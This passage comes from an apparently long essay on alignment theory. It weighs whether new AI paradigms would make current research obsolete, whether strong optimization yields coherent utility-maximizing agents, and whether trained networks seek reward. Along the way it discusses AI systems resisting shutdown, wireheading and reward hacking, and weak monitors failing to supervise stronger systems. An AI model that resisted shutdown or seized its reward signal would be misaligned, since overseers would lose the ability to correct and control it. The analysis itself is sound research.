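| Lindy's law, sixteen-year-old paradigm | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Under Lindy's law the yearly risk falls as a paradigm gets older. The post suggests that this may underestimate the pace of change, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems may soon do much of the research. Developers could also put a discovery to use sooner. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power to test a promising idea at full size.

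All four rows leave out something more important. They treat the arrival of dangerous AI and the change of methods as unrelated events. If current methods can't produce dangerous AI, it won't arrive until they change, however soon or late that is. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that current methods can't do it, and that dangerous AI is three years away either way. The chance that methods change first is then

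0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.57

This is four times the figure from the simple model. Expecting dangerous AI soon therefore weakens the argument only to the extent that one expects it to come from current methods. Most people with short timelines do expect that, since the success of language models is their main reason for thinking dangerous AI will come soon.

The model also treats replacement as all or nothing. In practice, developers might keep the transformer and pretraining but add a way for the system to keep learning after release. An engineer could reasonably call that the same paradigm, even if it made the system much harder to align.

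### Who expects another change?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever training or tools developers add. He expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI", which would use the same learning tricks as the human brain and would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. This change would make most research on current systems far less useful.

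Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks it's more or less one general learning algorithm. The plan for it has to fit in the human genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people have used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which resembles a task on the African savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet.

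Byrnes thinks such an algorithm could have gone unfound despite the money at stake. He admits that breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that people also took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. He doesn't argue for his claim that language models will fall short, and says we will probably find out quite soon. He isn't sure it matters if language models discover the new paradigm, since people will then face the same dangerous system.

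*Foom & Doom 2* sets out why he thinks the new systems would be harder to align:

- They wouldn't learn by imitating human text, so they wouldn't pick up human habits of kindness and honesty along the way.
- Programmers would have to write the reward in code, and the system's desires would follow the code even where it differed from what the programmers meant.
- The system would keep changing as it learned, so good intentions today wouldn't guarantee good intentions later.

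The last difference would also make the system harder to supervise. Suppose it has spent six months planning a new company. A weaker AI that checks one decision in a thousand can't judge that decision without learning most of what the stronger system learned in those six months.

Byrnes also expects the change to be sudden. He guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. If a new paradigm took a decade to mature, alignment researchers could wait for it and then switch. Rohin Shah recommended roughly this several years ago, when he argued that a small field should concentrate on the leading paradigm and be ready to move. If Byrnes is right, researchers would have almost no time to switch.

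There is little evidence for such a sudden change. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* replied that language models also have a simple core, one that would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to get from there to current systems. The reader also thought the brain looked far more complicated than a language model. Byrnes gives good reasons to think a better learning algorithm exists, but we can infer little from that about how long people would need to make it work.

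In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict a less drastic change. Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, and Sutton helped found the field. They argue that developers have so far relied on human data, including expert examples and preferences, and that the next generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. This fits Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson". As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* (2025) explains, people keep trying to build their own insights into AI, but systems that learn for themselves with a lot of computation keep outperforming those attempts.

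Silver has since acted on this prediction by raising over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a company whose systems are supposed to learn without imitating people. He is modeling the approach on AlphaZero, a 2017 program that beat a leading chess engine without having studied any human games. If he succeeds, his systems will get their intelligence from trial and error, which in current models mostly refines what they learned from text. Developers would then lose the human influence that Marblestone thinks makes language models easier to align, even if they kept gradient descent and the transformer.

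LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has also raised over $1 billion. He wants to build systems that learn how the world works mainly by watching it, then use that knowledge to predict the effects of their actions and plan. A robot using an early version of this approach learned to move objects it had never seen before. A system that compares possible futures and picks the best one would be closer to the agents in the older theory than a chatbot is. How dangerous it was would depend on where its criteria for choosing came from.

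These founders have a financial interest in claiming that current methods aren't enough, and none of their companies has a general system that rivals the leading language models. Oliver Cameron, who runs a start-up that builds world models (systems that predict how their surroundings will change), told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose world models are roughly where language models were in 2019, at the time of GPT-2.

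### Who expects current methods to be enough?

In 2026, more prominent people say that current methods will probably be enough with some additions than say that nothing new is needed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 per cent. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs. The publication Transformer nevertheless found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and said language models were increasingly likely to reach some threshold of general intelligence before another paradigm could overtake them.

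*New Paradigms Won't Save You* explains why this might happen even if better methods exist. In the past, new paradigms let developers keep scaling after more computation had stopped improving results under the old one. While language models are still improving, companies have little reason to take a risk on anything else. If progress stalled, they would try the alternatives they already had, and one would probably work within months.

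Predictions that current methods are nearly sufficient have a poor track record. Carlini recalls in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that in the 1970s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. But unlike Minsky, people who trust scaling today can point to years of measured improvement, which makes their forecast for the next few years fairly strong. It is weaker evidence that the improvement will continue all the way to systems that could take power.

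### Is "future algorithms will be different" an excuse?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected to the whole argument in 2024, in the same discussion of reinforcement learning where Lawrence Chan gave his recollections. Pope had often said that real reinforcement learning algorithms didn't look very dangerous or agent-like, and people often replied that future algorithms would be different and more dangerous. He thought this reply gave them an unlimited excuse never to learn from current evidence.

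He added that the prediction had a poor track record. The core of the best reinforcement learning algorithms had barely changed in over three decades, and PPO, a standard method from 2017, was a modified version of REINFORCE. The AI company Cohere had recently found that REINFORCE itself worked better than PPO for training language models on human preferences.

One participant responded by citing DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict which actions will succeed. It reportedly achieved record results on a range of problems, and it seemed closer than a chatbot to an agent that maximizes something. The same participant dismissed the Cohere result, arguing that training on human preferences doesn't give a language model new abilities. Another conceded that assuming the future will resemble the past has a great track record, but pointed out that alignment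 researchers have to predict the future, which has never been exactly like the past. This participant also expected people to turn good language models into agents on purpose, simply by telling them to make and carry out a plan, which would require no new algorithm.

Pope is right that future methods are no reason to dismiss every present observation. His evidence from algorithms is weaker, because developers can greatly change what they use an algorithm for without changing the algorithm. The same update rule can adjust a chatbot's tone or build a game-player's skills from nothing. The first reasoning models came out later in the year Pope was writing, and their developers gave policy-gradient learning a much larger role without replacing it.

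His objection also applies more strongly to someone who treats all experiments on current models as irrelevant, and so can't learn from them, than it does to Byrnes. Byrnes accepts that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence about current language models. He also names the features that he thinks make them safer than their successors, so other people can check whether new systems still have those features.

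### What would count against the argument?

*Foom & Doom 1* contains one fairly clear test. Byrnes predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. If scaling up today's training produced a model that did this, Byrnes would be wrong about the limits of language models, and the premise would have failed for at least one very capable system.

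But Byrnes also thinks that if language models did get that far, it would probably be because reinforcement learning had come to determine much more of their behaviour and because they could keep learning. He could then say that the dangerous change had happened, even though the systems were still called language models. That might be true, but the argument is testable only if its defenders say beforehand how much change would count.

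Waiting to see whether methods change would teach us little. The chance of ten years without a replacement is 0.60 under the 5 per cent model and 0.90 under a more stable model in which the yearly chance of replacement is 1 per cent. Ten years without one would therefore favour the more stable model by only 1.5 to 1.

Researchers could test Greenblatt's claim about transfer by training small systems that plan and learn mainly from reward, then trying techniques developed for language models on them. If those techniques kept working as the systems grew more capable, the prospect of a paradigm change would be a much weaker reason to build theory that doesn't depend on a particular paradigm.

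## Does strong optimization have to produce coherent agents?

Premise 2 of the argument for method-independent theory is that strong optimization produces coherent agents whatever the method. Its defenders have mostly relied on a theorem from the 1940s and an argument about agents that lose money by trading in circles.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can describe an agent's preferences. In their theory, agents choose between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a lottery with only one entry. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. The theorem uses four axioms:

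- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The agent can compare everything with everything else.
- **Transitivity.** If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Independence.** If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for any Z and any probability p between 0 and 1. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
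- **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Nothing is so bad that the agent would give up something better to avoid even the tiniest risk of it.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

X ≽ Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)]

To see where the numbers come from, suppose an agent prefers going to Rome over Paris, and Paris over staying at home. We can give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Paris and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of Rome and a 30 per cent chance of home, then Paris has a utility of 0.7. The agent will therefore choose Paris over a coin toss between Rome and home, which has an expected utility of 0.5. If we doubled all the utilities, they would still describe the same choices.

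The theorem doesn't imply that any real system satisfies the axioms, or that a system satisfying them calculates utilities. It also has nothing to do with losing money. To predict anything about AI from the theorem, we need a separate reason to think that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms.

### From avoiding losses to consistent preferences

The usual argument that it does is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 in cash.

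| Swap | The agent now has | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 10 |
| A for C | C | 9 |
| C for B | B | 8 |
| B for A | A | 7 |

One loop costs the agent 3 and leaves it back with A. It will repeat the loop until it runs out of money. No utility function fits its preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses cases like this to argue that such preferences are irrational. AI safety researchers have used them to argue that advanced AI systems won't have such preferences. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument. He imagined someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who therefore wastes a lot of time taking taxis between them.

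Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of his examples is a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. Suppose he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Buying the machine instead would have saved two more people and left him $900,000. To avoid such mistakes, he has to act roughly as if he had put a single price on a life, paying for whatever costs less per life and refusing whatever costs more. Even if he finds such a price repugnant and never thinks of a number, someone who watched his decisions could work out a price that fits them.

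A strategy is dominated if another does better in at least one respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Yudkowsky argued that we can describe any agent that avoids dominated strategies as having consistent utilities and weighting them by probabilities when it is uncertain. He admitted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a machine far more intelligent than us were incoherent in some subtle way, it would probably still look coherent to us.

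Defenders argue that strong optimization produces coherent agents because it removes waste, and a system that wastes nothing looks like an expected-utility maximizer. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) identifies three assumptions in this argument: that violating any of the expected-utility axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, that advanced AI will avoid exposing itself to such losses, and that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three as they stand, but thinks a weaker version of the argument survives.

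### Agents that can't compare everything

Continuity is the axiom with the least support from money pumps. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some catastrophe, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. That may be odd, but each penny reduces the risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims to have compelling money pumps only for the other three axioms. According to Bales, defenders could do without continuity or assume it to keep the model simple.

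Completeness matters more, though it looks harmless. It requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can do neither, even if it will pick one when it has to. If you are indifferent between two jars that each contain ten dollars and someone adds a dollar to one, you will prefer that one. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one gap violates completeness.

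Let A+ be the egg with the dollar, A the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either of them. If a utility function described this agent, then options between which it had no preference would have equal utility:

u(A+) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A)

It follows that u(A+) = u(A). But the agent prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+) to be greater than u(A), so no utility function represents its preferences.

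The agent could lose a dollar for nothing in two trades. It starts with A+, and someone offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference between them, so it may agree. If the same person then offers A for B, it may agree again. To prevent this, Thornley proposed a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took B, and A is worse than A+, so it now refuses A and keeps the album. Following the rule doesn't require it to act against its preferences, because it never preferred A to B.

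According to Thornley, the rule blocks every money pump against incomplete preferences. He also gave a proof that following it never requires an agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. He argued that if an agent lost money because it didn't know what was coming, its ignorance could be to blame rather than its preferences.

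Gustafsson's money pump for completeness relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. By that standard, the agent should ignore that it once had A+. Even if the principle is right about rationality, it doesn't show that AI systems will ignore what they have given up, and a system could easily keep a record of it. Thornley also noted that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

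Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future and has incomplete preferences. He pointed out that a rock can't be money-pumped either, but only because it has no preferences. Other critics thought that an agent with one gap in its preferences would hardly differ from a utility maximizer. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of gaps. But he accepted that people who built the most powerful agent they could, without understanding it, might well end up with something close to a utility maximizer. He mainly wanted to reject the idea that an agent built with incomplete preferences would probably turn into a utility maximizer later. One reader thought safety researchers could look into whether agents with gaps can be made to accept correction, if utility maximizers can't.

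Rohin Shah pointed out that a theorem of the kind Yudkowsky wanted holds for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, and Thornley agreed. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a response to Thornley, makes the more general claim precise and attempts to disprove it. Avoiding dominated strategies therefore isn't enough to make an agent a utility maximizer.

### Markets and committees

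Ordinary systems can have incomplete preferences. Wentworth had already suggested treating an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with consistent preferences. Suppose one member wants money and the other wants keepsakes. Neither objects to choosing A+ over A, but they disagree about the egg and the album, so the committee has a preferential gap between those two. Similarly, a market may lack a utility function even if every trader has one, because the market's behaviour depends on how much wealth each trader has.

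Under Wentworth's rule, such an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. The committee would never swap A+ for B, so the money pump couldn't start. But Thornley noticed that this rule can also leave the committee worse off. If the committee has A and can swap A for B and then B for A+, it refuses the first trade and ends up with A when it could have had A+.

Losses like this give the members a reason to bargain. Suppose the committee will receive two offers. The first raises one member's utility by 10 and lowers the other's by 1, and the second does the reverse. If each member vetoes the offer that would hurt them, neither gains anything, but if they agree beforehand to accept both, each gains 9. If the members made every deal of this kind, including deals to decide by lottery, the committee would act as though it were maximizing a single weighted sum of their utilities. A critic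 of Thornley similarly thought Wentworth's markets would look more like utility maximizers if they could also trade across time. But bargaining works only if the members can foresee the offers and hold each other to their agreements.

### What does inconsistency cost?

Even when an inconsistency could cost an agent something, removing it may not be worthwhile. Bales gives the example of company boards, which usually decide by majority vote although companies compete fiercely. Suppose three board members rank three plans:

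- Alice: Z, then X, then Y
- Bob: X, then Y, then Z
- Carol: Y, then Z, then X

Two of the board's three members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board has the same circular preferences as the agent in the money pump. Presumably either this rarely harms companies much, or majority voting has advantages that make up for it.

Bales argues that an AI would gain less from consistency than it seems. To exploit an agent's circular preferences, someone has to know about them, want to exploit them, and be able to supply the goods being traded. And an agent that satisfies every axiom can still fall victim to fraud, threats or a better-informed trader.

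Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers could spend the same effort making the system better at something else, such as understanding the stock market. Maximizing expected utility exactly takes an impossible amount of computation if the agent's model of the world is detailed enough. An AI with circular preferences also might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A but designs a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will spend resources to replace C with A, which the first AI considers worse.

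Bales also mentions evidence that people violate the axioms in ways that many other animals don't, perhaps because people's preferences respond to more details. Greater intelligence might then make an agent less consistent. Researchers can measure whether this happens in AI models.

These points are stronger against deliberate exploitation than against ordinary waste. Omohundro's traveller still pays for the taxis even though nobody is trying to cheat her. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that if developers grade an AI in training on the outcomes of its actions, it will get worse grades when it goes in circles. Bales accepts that an agent may need some protection against losses that happen without an exploiter. He concludes that optimization probably pushes AI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximizer, especially in situations that it is likely to encounter and that carry a serious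 risk of exploitation. This conclusion is much weaker than the original premise, because an agent could remain inconsistent in situations that rarely came up in training.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 Shah argued that even if an advanced AI satisfies all four axioms, we can't predict anything about its behaviour from that fact alone, because every behaviour fits some utility function.

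The function is easy to construct. Let *h* be a complete history of everything a system observes and does, and let π be the system's policy. Then define

U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π would choose at that point

U(*h*) = 0 otherwise

A system that follows π always gets the maximum utility of 1, so it maximizes expected utility whatever π is. A robot that only twitches is a perfect utility maximizer by this standard, although it never acquires resources or resists being switched off.

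The same is true of the agent that paid 3 to trade in a circle. Bales shows that we can describe this agent as preferring C to A at the first step, B to C at the second, and A to B at the third. These preferences concern different times, so they don't form a circle. The trades are wasteful only if the agent cares about what it has at the end.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's point that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness, which is the degree to which steering toward particular outcomes across varied circumstances explains a system's behaviour. But AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* still treats the arguments as a reason to expect pressure toward it. According to a commenter on Shah's argument, this pressure might arise because a part of an AI that cares about outcomes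 has a reason to get rid of habits that interfere with them. This assumes that the AI already cares about some outcomes and can change its own habits.

Another reply is that Shah's utility function is absurdly complicated because it just copies the policy. Perhaps we should expect real systems to fit simpler ones. Bales thinks this could make the theory more informative, but simplicity alone doesn't lead to dangerous goals. For example, "Do what a polite person would do next" is a fairly simple standard, and it isn't about the state of the world next year.

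Yudkowsky replied that Shah had missed how the argument works. He said that systems learn in environments that reward later outcomes, so we shouldn't expect them to have arbitrary preferences about histories. Another participant thought this reply supplied a missing half of the argument. Defenders have to explain both why an AI would care about outcomes and what a capable AI would do if it did. The coherence arguments address only the second question, and Yudkowsky's answer to the first depends on a fact about how people train AI.

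The same participant imagined a pretend stock market run by bored high-school students who don't care about the play money and want prices to hit funny numbers like 69 and 666. Nobody would take the easy profits this created. A critic replied that students who traded like this would soon run out of money, so anyone who did want profits would come to dominate the market. Both can be right, because the market becomes coherent if some traders want money and having money gives them more influence. Similarly, an AI is more likely to pursue outcomes consistently if developers keep the versions that achieve outcomes and discard the rest.

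Shah expects people to build goal-directed AI, because they have goals and want help achieving them. He objects only to the claim that goal-directed AI is mathematically inevitable. Theorems about power-seeking have a similar limitation, since they also need assumptions about which goals a system is likely to have.

### The argument from long tasks

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares defended the premise without using the axioms. People were pointing out that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asking when those who had expected goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long, difficult tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that he considered this more or less the same fact as their not seeming to want anything.

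He used "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behaviour, in which a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Long projects need this sort of persistence because nobody can plan for every surprise. A project with twenty experiments and three possible results for each has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of results. Writing a separate plan for each sequence would be hopeless, so it is much easier to decide what to do as each result arrives. But a system that keeps revising its plan will finish the project only if it keeps returning to the same target.

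This argument supports goal-directedness rather than full coherence. An agent with preferential gaps could still be relentless about finishing a project. Like Wentworth, Soares thought the target might not be the one the developers trained for. In that case, the developers' attempt to shut the system down would be one more obstacle for it to get around. He admitted he had given even less argument for this part.

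Paul Christiano thought Soares was using "want" in two senses. A language model that is good at answering "Which action would get the most X?" can answer the same question about Y. If that counts as wanting, people can change what the model wants by changing the prompt. The arguments for AI risk require wants that people can't easily control or test for. Christiano agreed that more powerful systems were more likely to want things, but he expected this to come from training them to get high reward in many contexts, rather than from long tasks in particular.

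Another participant defended Soares by separating the question of whether systems that can carry out long projects will want things at all from the question of whether people will be able to see and control what those systems want. On this reading, Soares may well be right that they will want things, but his claim is much less alarming, because a company could have a very persistent AI whose manager sets its aims each morning.

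Ryan Greenblatt described how such a system might work. Suppose an AI is trained by having a human reviewer rate each hour of its work by how much it seemed to help, and then spends six months on a project. The AI might learn to do what looks useful to the reviewer without ever caring how the project turns out. Greenblatt compared this to an employee who thinks only about today's tasks while a manager thinks about the long term. He conceded that the hourly ratings might make the AI less effective. He also said language-model agents would lose this kind of safety if most of their ability came from extensive reinforcement learning instead of imitating people.

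One commenter accepted the argument for projects that keep running into surprises, but not for design work, which may involve fewer surprises. Another asked for predictions that would distinguish Soares's theory from its rivals, and offered his own prediction that AI would soon write novels as good as those in a typical bookstore while remaining as tool-like as GPT-4. Others pointed out that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", so both sides could claim that a successful AI novelist supported their view.

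A later review posted under Soares's essay listed three ways an AI that wants things might not be disastrous. The AI could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other aims. Its wants could be structured so that betrayal never looked attractive, even in unfamiliar situations. Or people could choose to keep a human involved rather than build AI that pursues long-term goals by itself, despite the economic pressure to automate. The essay doesn't rule out any of these.

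### What else does the premise need?

The strongest version of premise 2 that survives these objections is conditional. If a system has preferences over outcomes and is penalized for pursuing those outcomes inconsistently across a wide range of tasks, it will probably come to resemble a coherent agent across that range. Mathematics helps explain why these conditions lead to coherence, but researchers have to study a real system to find out whether it meets them.

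For the first condition, researchers need to know whether a system's choices depend on what will happen in the world or on something else, such as what a person would write next or what a reviewer would approve of. They could change only an action's consequences and see whether the system still chooses that action. A system that imitates people might pass this test when it imitates someone with a goal, so researchers would also need to check whether the goal stays the same when the prompt changes.

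Whether the second condition holds depends on training and competition. Developers who score only the final result penalize waste when it makes success less likely. If they don't also penalize the use of time or computing power, a system can waste a lot of both and still get a full score. Developers who score each step penalize whatever looks bad to the scorer, which may not include inconsistency.

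Breadth matters because a system can be coherent in only one area. A good chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, but it has no goals outside chess. The case for danger depends on goals that extend over long periods and many situations, and a system could learn such goals only if its training favored them. How many kinds of task the training would have to include is also an empirical question.

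All three conditions depend on how developers build and train the system, so two methods that apply equally strong optimization could produce systems with very different degrees of coherence. That would conflict with premise 2, which was supposed to hold for any method.

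## Did the coherent-agent picture misdescribe trained networks?

Alignment researchers formed their picture of advanced AI before anyone had a capable language model. Between 2022 and 2024, some of them compared that picture with the models companies were training and concluded that it was wrong. They made five main objections, and a reader can accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

### Does a trained network seek reward?

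In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically produces a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. He expected such a system, once it was intelligent enough, to take control of the signal instead of doing its task, a failure called wireheading. He concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising.

Alex Turner, who wrote his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this gets the role of reward wrong. He was mainly discussing policy-gradient learning, which developers use to train language models. In its simplest form, it changes the policy after each action like this:

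new θ = θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a)

Here θ is the policy's weights, R is the reward, and π(a) is the probability the policy gave the action it took. The last term, ∇ log π(a), is the change in the weights that most increases this probability. The learning rate α is a small number that keeps each step short.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and consists of just two scores, both 0. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

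π(first) = e^(first score) / (e^(first score) + e^(second score))

so each action starts with a probability of 0.50. The policy happens to take the first action and gets a reward of 1. For this policy, ∇ log π(first) is +0.5 for the first score and −0.5 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores become 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of the first action rises to about 0.525.

| Reward for the first action | Its probability after the update |
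|---|---|
| 2 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.475 |

The reward affects only the size and direction of the update. Afterward, the policy still consists of two scores, neither of which represents reward. Practical algorithms such as PPO scale the update by how much better the result was than expected, rather than by the reward itself, but the policy still doesn't need to represent reward.

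Turner imagined someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the rubbish, such as its ability to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may eventually work out what the button does, but that doesn't give it a reason to press the button. If the robot pressed it, it would train itself to care about the button, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

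Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours seeking red things as much as seeking reward. Like Wentworth, he also pointed out that evolution didn't produce people who want what it selected for.

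Turner calls a system a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Reward hacking usually doesn't show that a system meets this definition. The claw that hovered in front of the ball found an unintended way to score well, but nobody tested whether it would have given up grasping altogether for a higher score.

In 2025 Turner withdrew an argument that had assumed a system would know nothing about reward early in reinforcement learning, so there would be no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models already learn about reward during pretraining. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously.

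Turner's critics replied that Bostrom was describing a different kind of algorithm. *Superintelligence* discusses learners that gradually build up an evaluation function, such as a program that learns to judge backgammon positions, and then use it to choose what to do. AlphaGo works somewhat like this. At each step of each game that it simulates, it tries the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

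where Q is the average estimated result of the positions that follow move *a* in position *s*, and u is a bonus for moves it hasn't explored much. If one move has a Q of 0.60 and a bonus of 0.05, and another has a Q of 0.55 and a bonus of 0.15, AlphaGo tries the second. Its reward comes from winning, so it is searching for reward in a fairly literal sense, although it considers only moves on a Go board and could never find a plan for tampering with the score.

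Turner accepted that a system like this could be driven by reward if most of its skill came from search. But he pointed out that AlphaZero, a later program of the same kind, still played extremely well without search, which suggests much of its skill was in the trained network.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued that Turner was wrong even about policy gradients. In a reply to the LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), he described a network that chooses between two levers, only the left of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull left. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until more training slowly changes its behavior.

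Gwern then imagined training a network with a memory in the same way, but showing it the rewards it has received so far. If the rewarded lever sometimes changes during training, this network can learn to detect the change. After the next change, it might pull the wrong lever five times and then switch, even though its weights haven't changed. The training algorithm has no concept of levers or reward, but it has produced a policy that tracks which lever is rewarded, much as evolution produced people who can plan without being able to plan itself.

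This shows that we can't infer what a policy does from the algorithm that trained it. It doesn't show that the network cares about reward in Turner's sense. The only task here is to get the reward, so his test can't separate caring about reward from doing the task. Gwern also mentioned that the network could be replaced by a rule that needs very little computation, roughly "after enough failures, try the other lever", and few people would say that a rule like that wants anything.

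Turner's objection therefore defeats the argument that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. It is a weaker objection to the theory of coherent agents, which doesn't say that the agent's goal has to be reward. *Embedded Agency* had already warned that a search using one objective might find an optimizer that pursues a different one. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts a narrower version of Turner's claims, but points out that the researchers do aim at reward, since they select for systems that get a lot of it.

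### Optimized or optimal?

After one update, the policy with two scores still takes the unrewarded action 47.5 per cent of the time. Training has optimized it for reward, but an optimal policy would never take that action.

Lawrence Chan thought alignment researchers had made two mistakes about trained policies. One was to assume that a policy must choose its actions by consulting the objective its developers trained it on. The other, which he thought Bostrom had made, was to assume that a policy optimized for an objective is optimal for it. The policy that gets the most reward may well wirehead, but training may never find that policy.

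Chan didn't think this happened because researchers were ignorant of the algorithms. Since 2016, he had heard people in the field explain that policy gradients give more weight to rewarded attempts, and he had taught the idea himself. He also warned that people could use it to support the opposite mistake, concluding that training can never produce a capable optimizer because it only makes rewarded actions more likely. Many academics had similarly concluded that predicting the next token could never produce anything intelligent.

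Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably reach the optimal policy eventually. But the proofs apply to problems small enough for the algorithm to keep a separate entry for every situation, and they assume that it tries every action. Turner pointed out that an AI that tried every action in the real world would quickly kill itself.

Turner's earlier work relied on optimal policies and included theorems showing that they tend to seek power in a broad class of environments. Richard Ngo told him that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. The best possible policy for a human, for example, would probably involve being born with enormous amounts of knowledge, so we can't learn how people behave by studying it. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the computer game StarCraft, but he could predict that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, wouldn't take over the world.

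Turner answered that researchers should start with a simple model and then add real-world complications, as a physicist might start by treating a cow as a sphere. He also said that knowing an agent is highly capable lets us rule out some behavior. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Ngo replied that some simple models leave people understanding less than before.

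Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that not listening had been a serious mistake. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he said he had misdirected thousands of hours into theorems about power-seeking. He still thinks the theorems may be informative about a system that plans with its own utility function.

The Kasparov argument works because we know Kasparov wants to win and can see two moves ahead. To reason the same way about an AI, researchers would need evidence about what it wants and how far ahead it can plan. A theorem about optimal policies doesn't provide evidence about either.

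This is the strongest of the objections to method-independent theory, because no training method produces an optimal policy in a world as complicated as ours. But not all of the theory assumes optimality. For example, even an agent that pursues its goals fairly clumsily could have a reason to keep people from pressing its shutdown button.

### Are language models only imitators?

Pretraining can change a network in exactly the same way as a reward does. Suppose a network gives two words equal probability of coming next, and the text uses the first. With a learning rate of 0.1 applied to the two words' scores, one pretraining step raises the first word's probability from 0.50 to 0.525.

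In pretraining, a person has already written the whole text, so the network's predictions can't affect what comes next. A network could become very good at predicting text without ever having been rewarded for changing anything.

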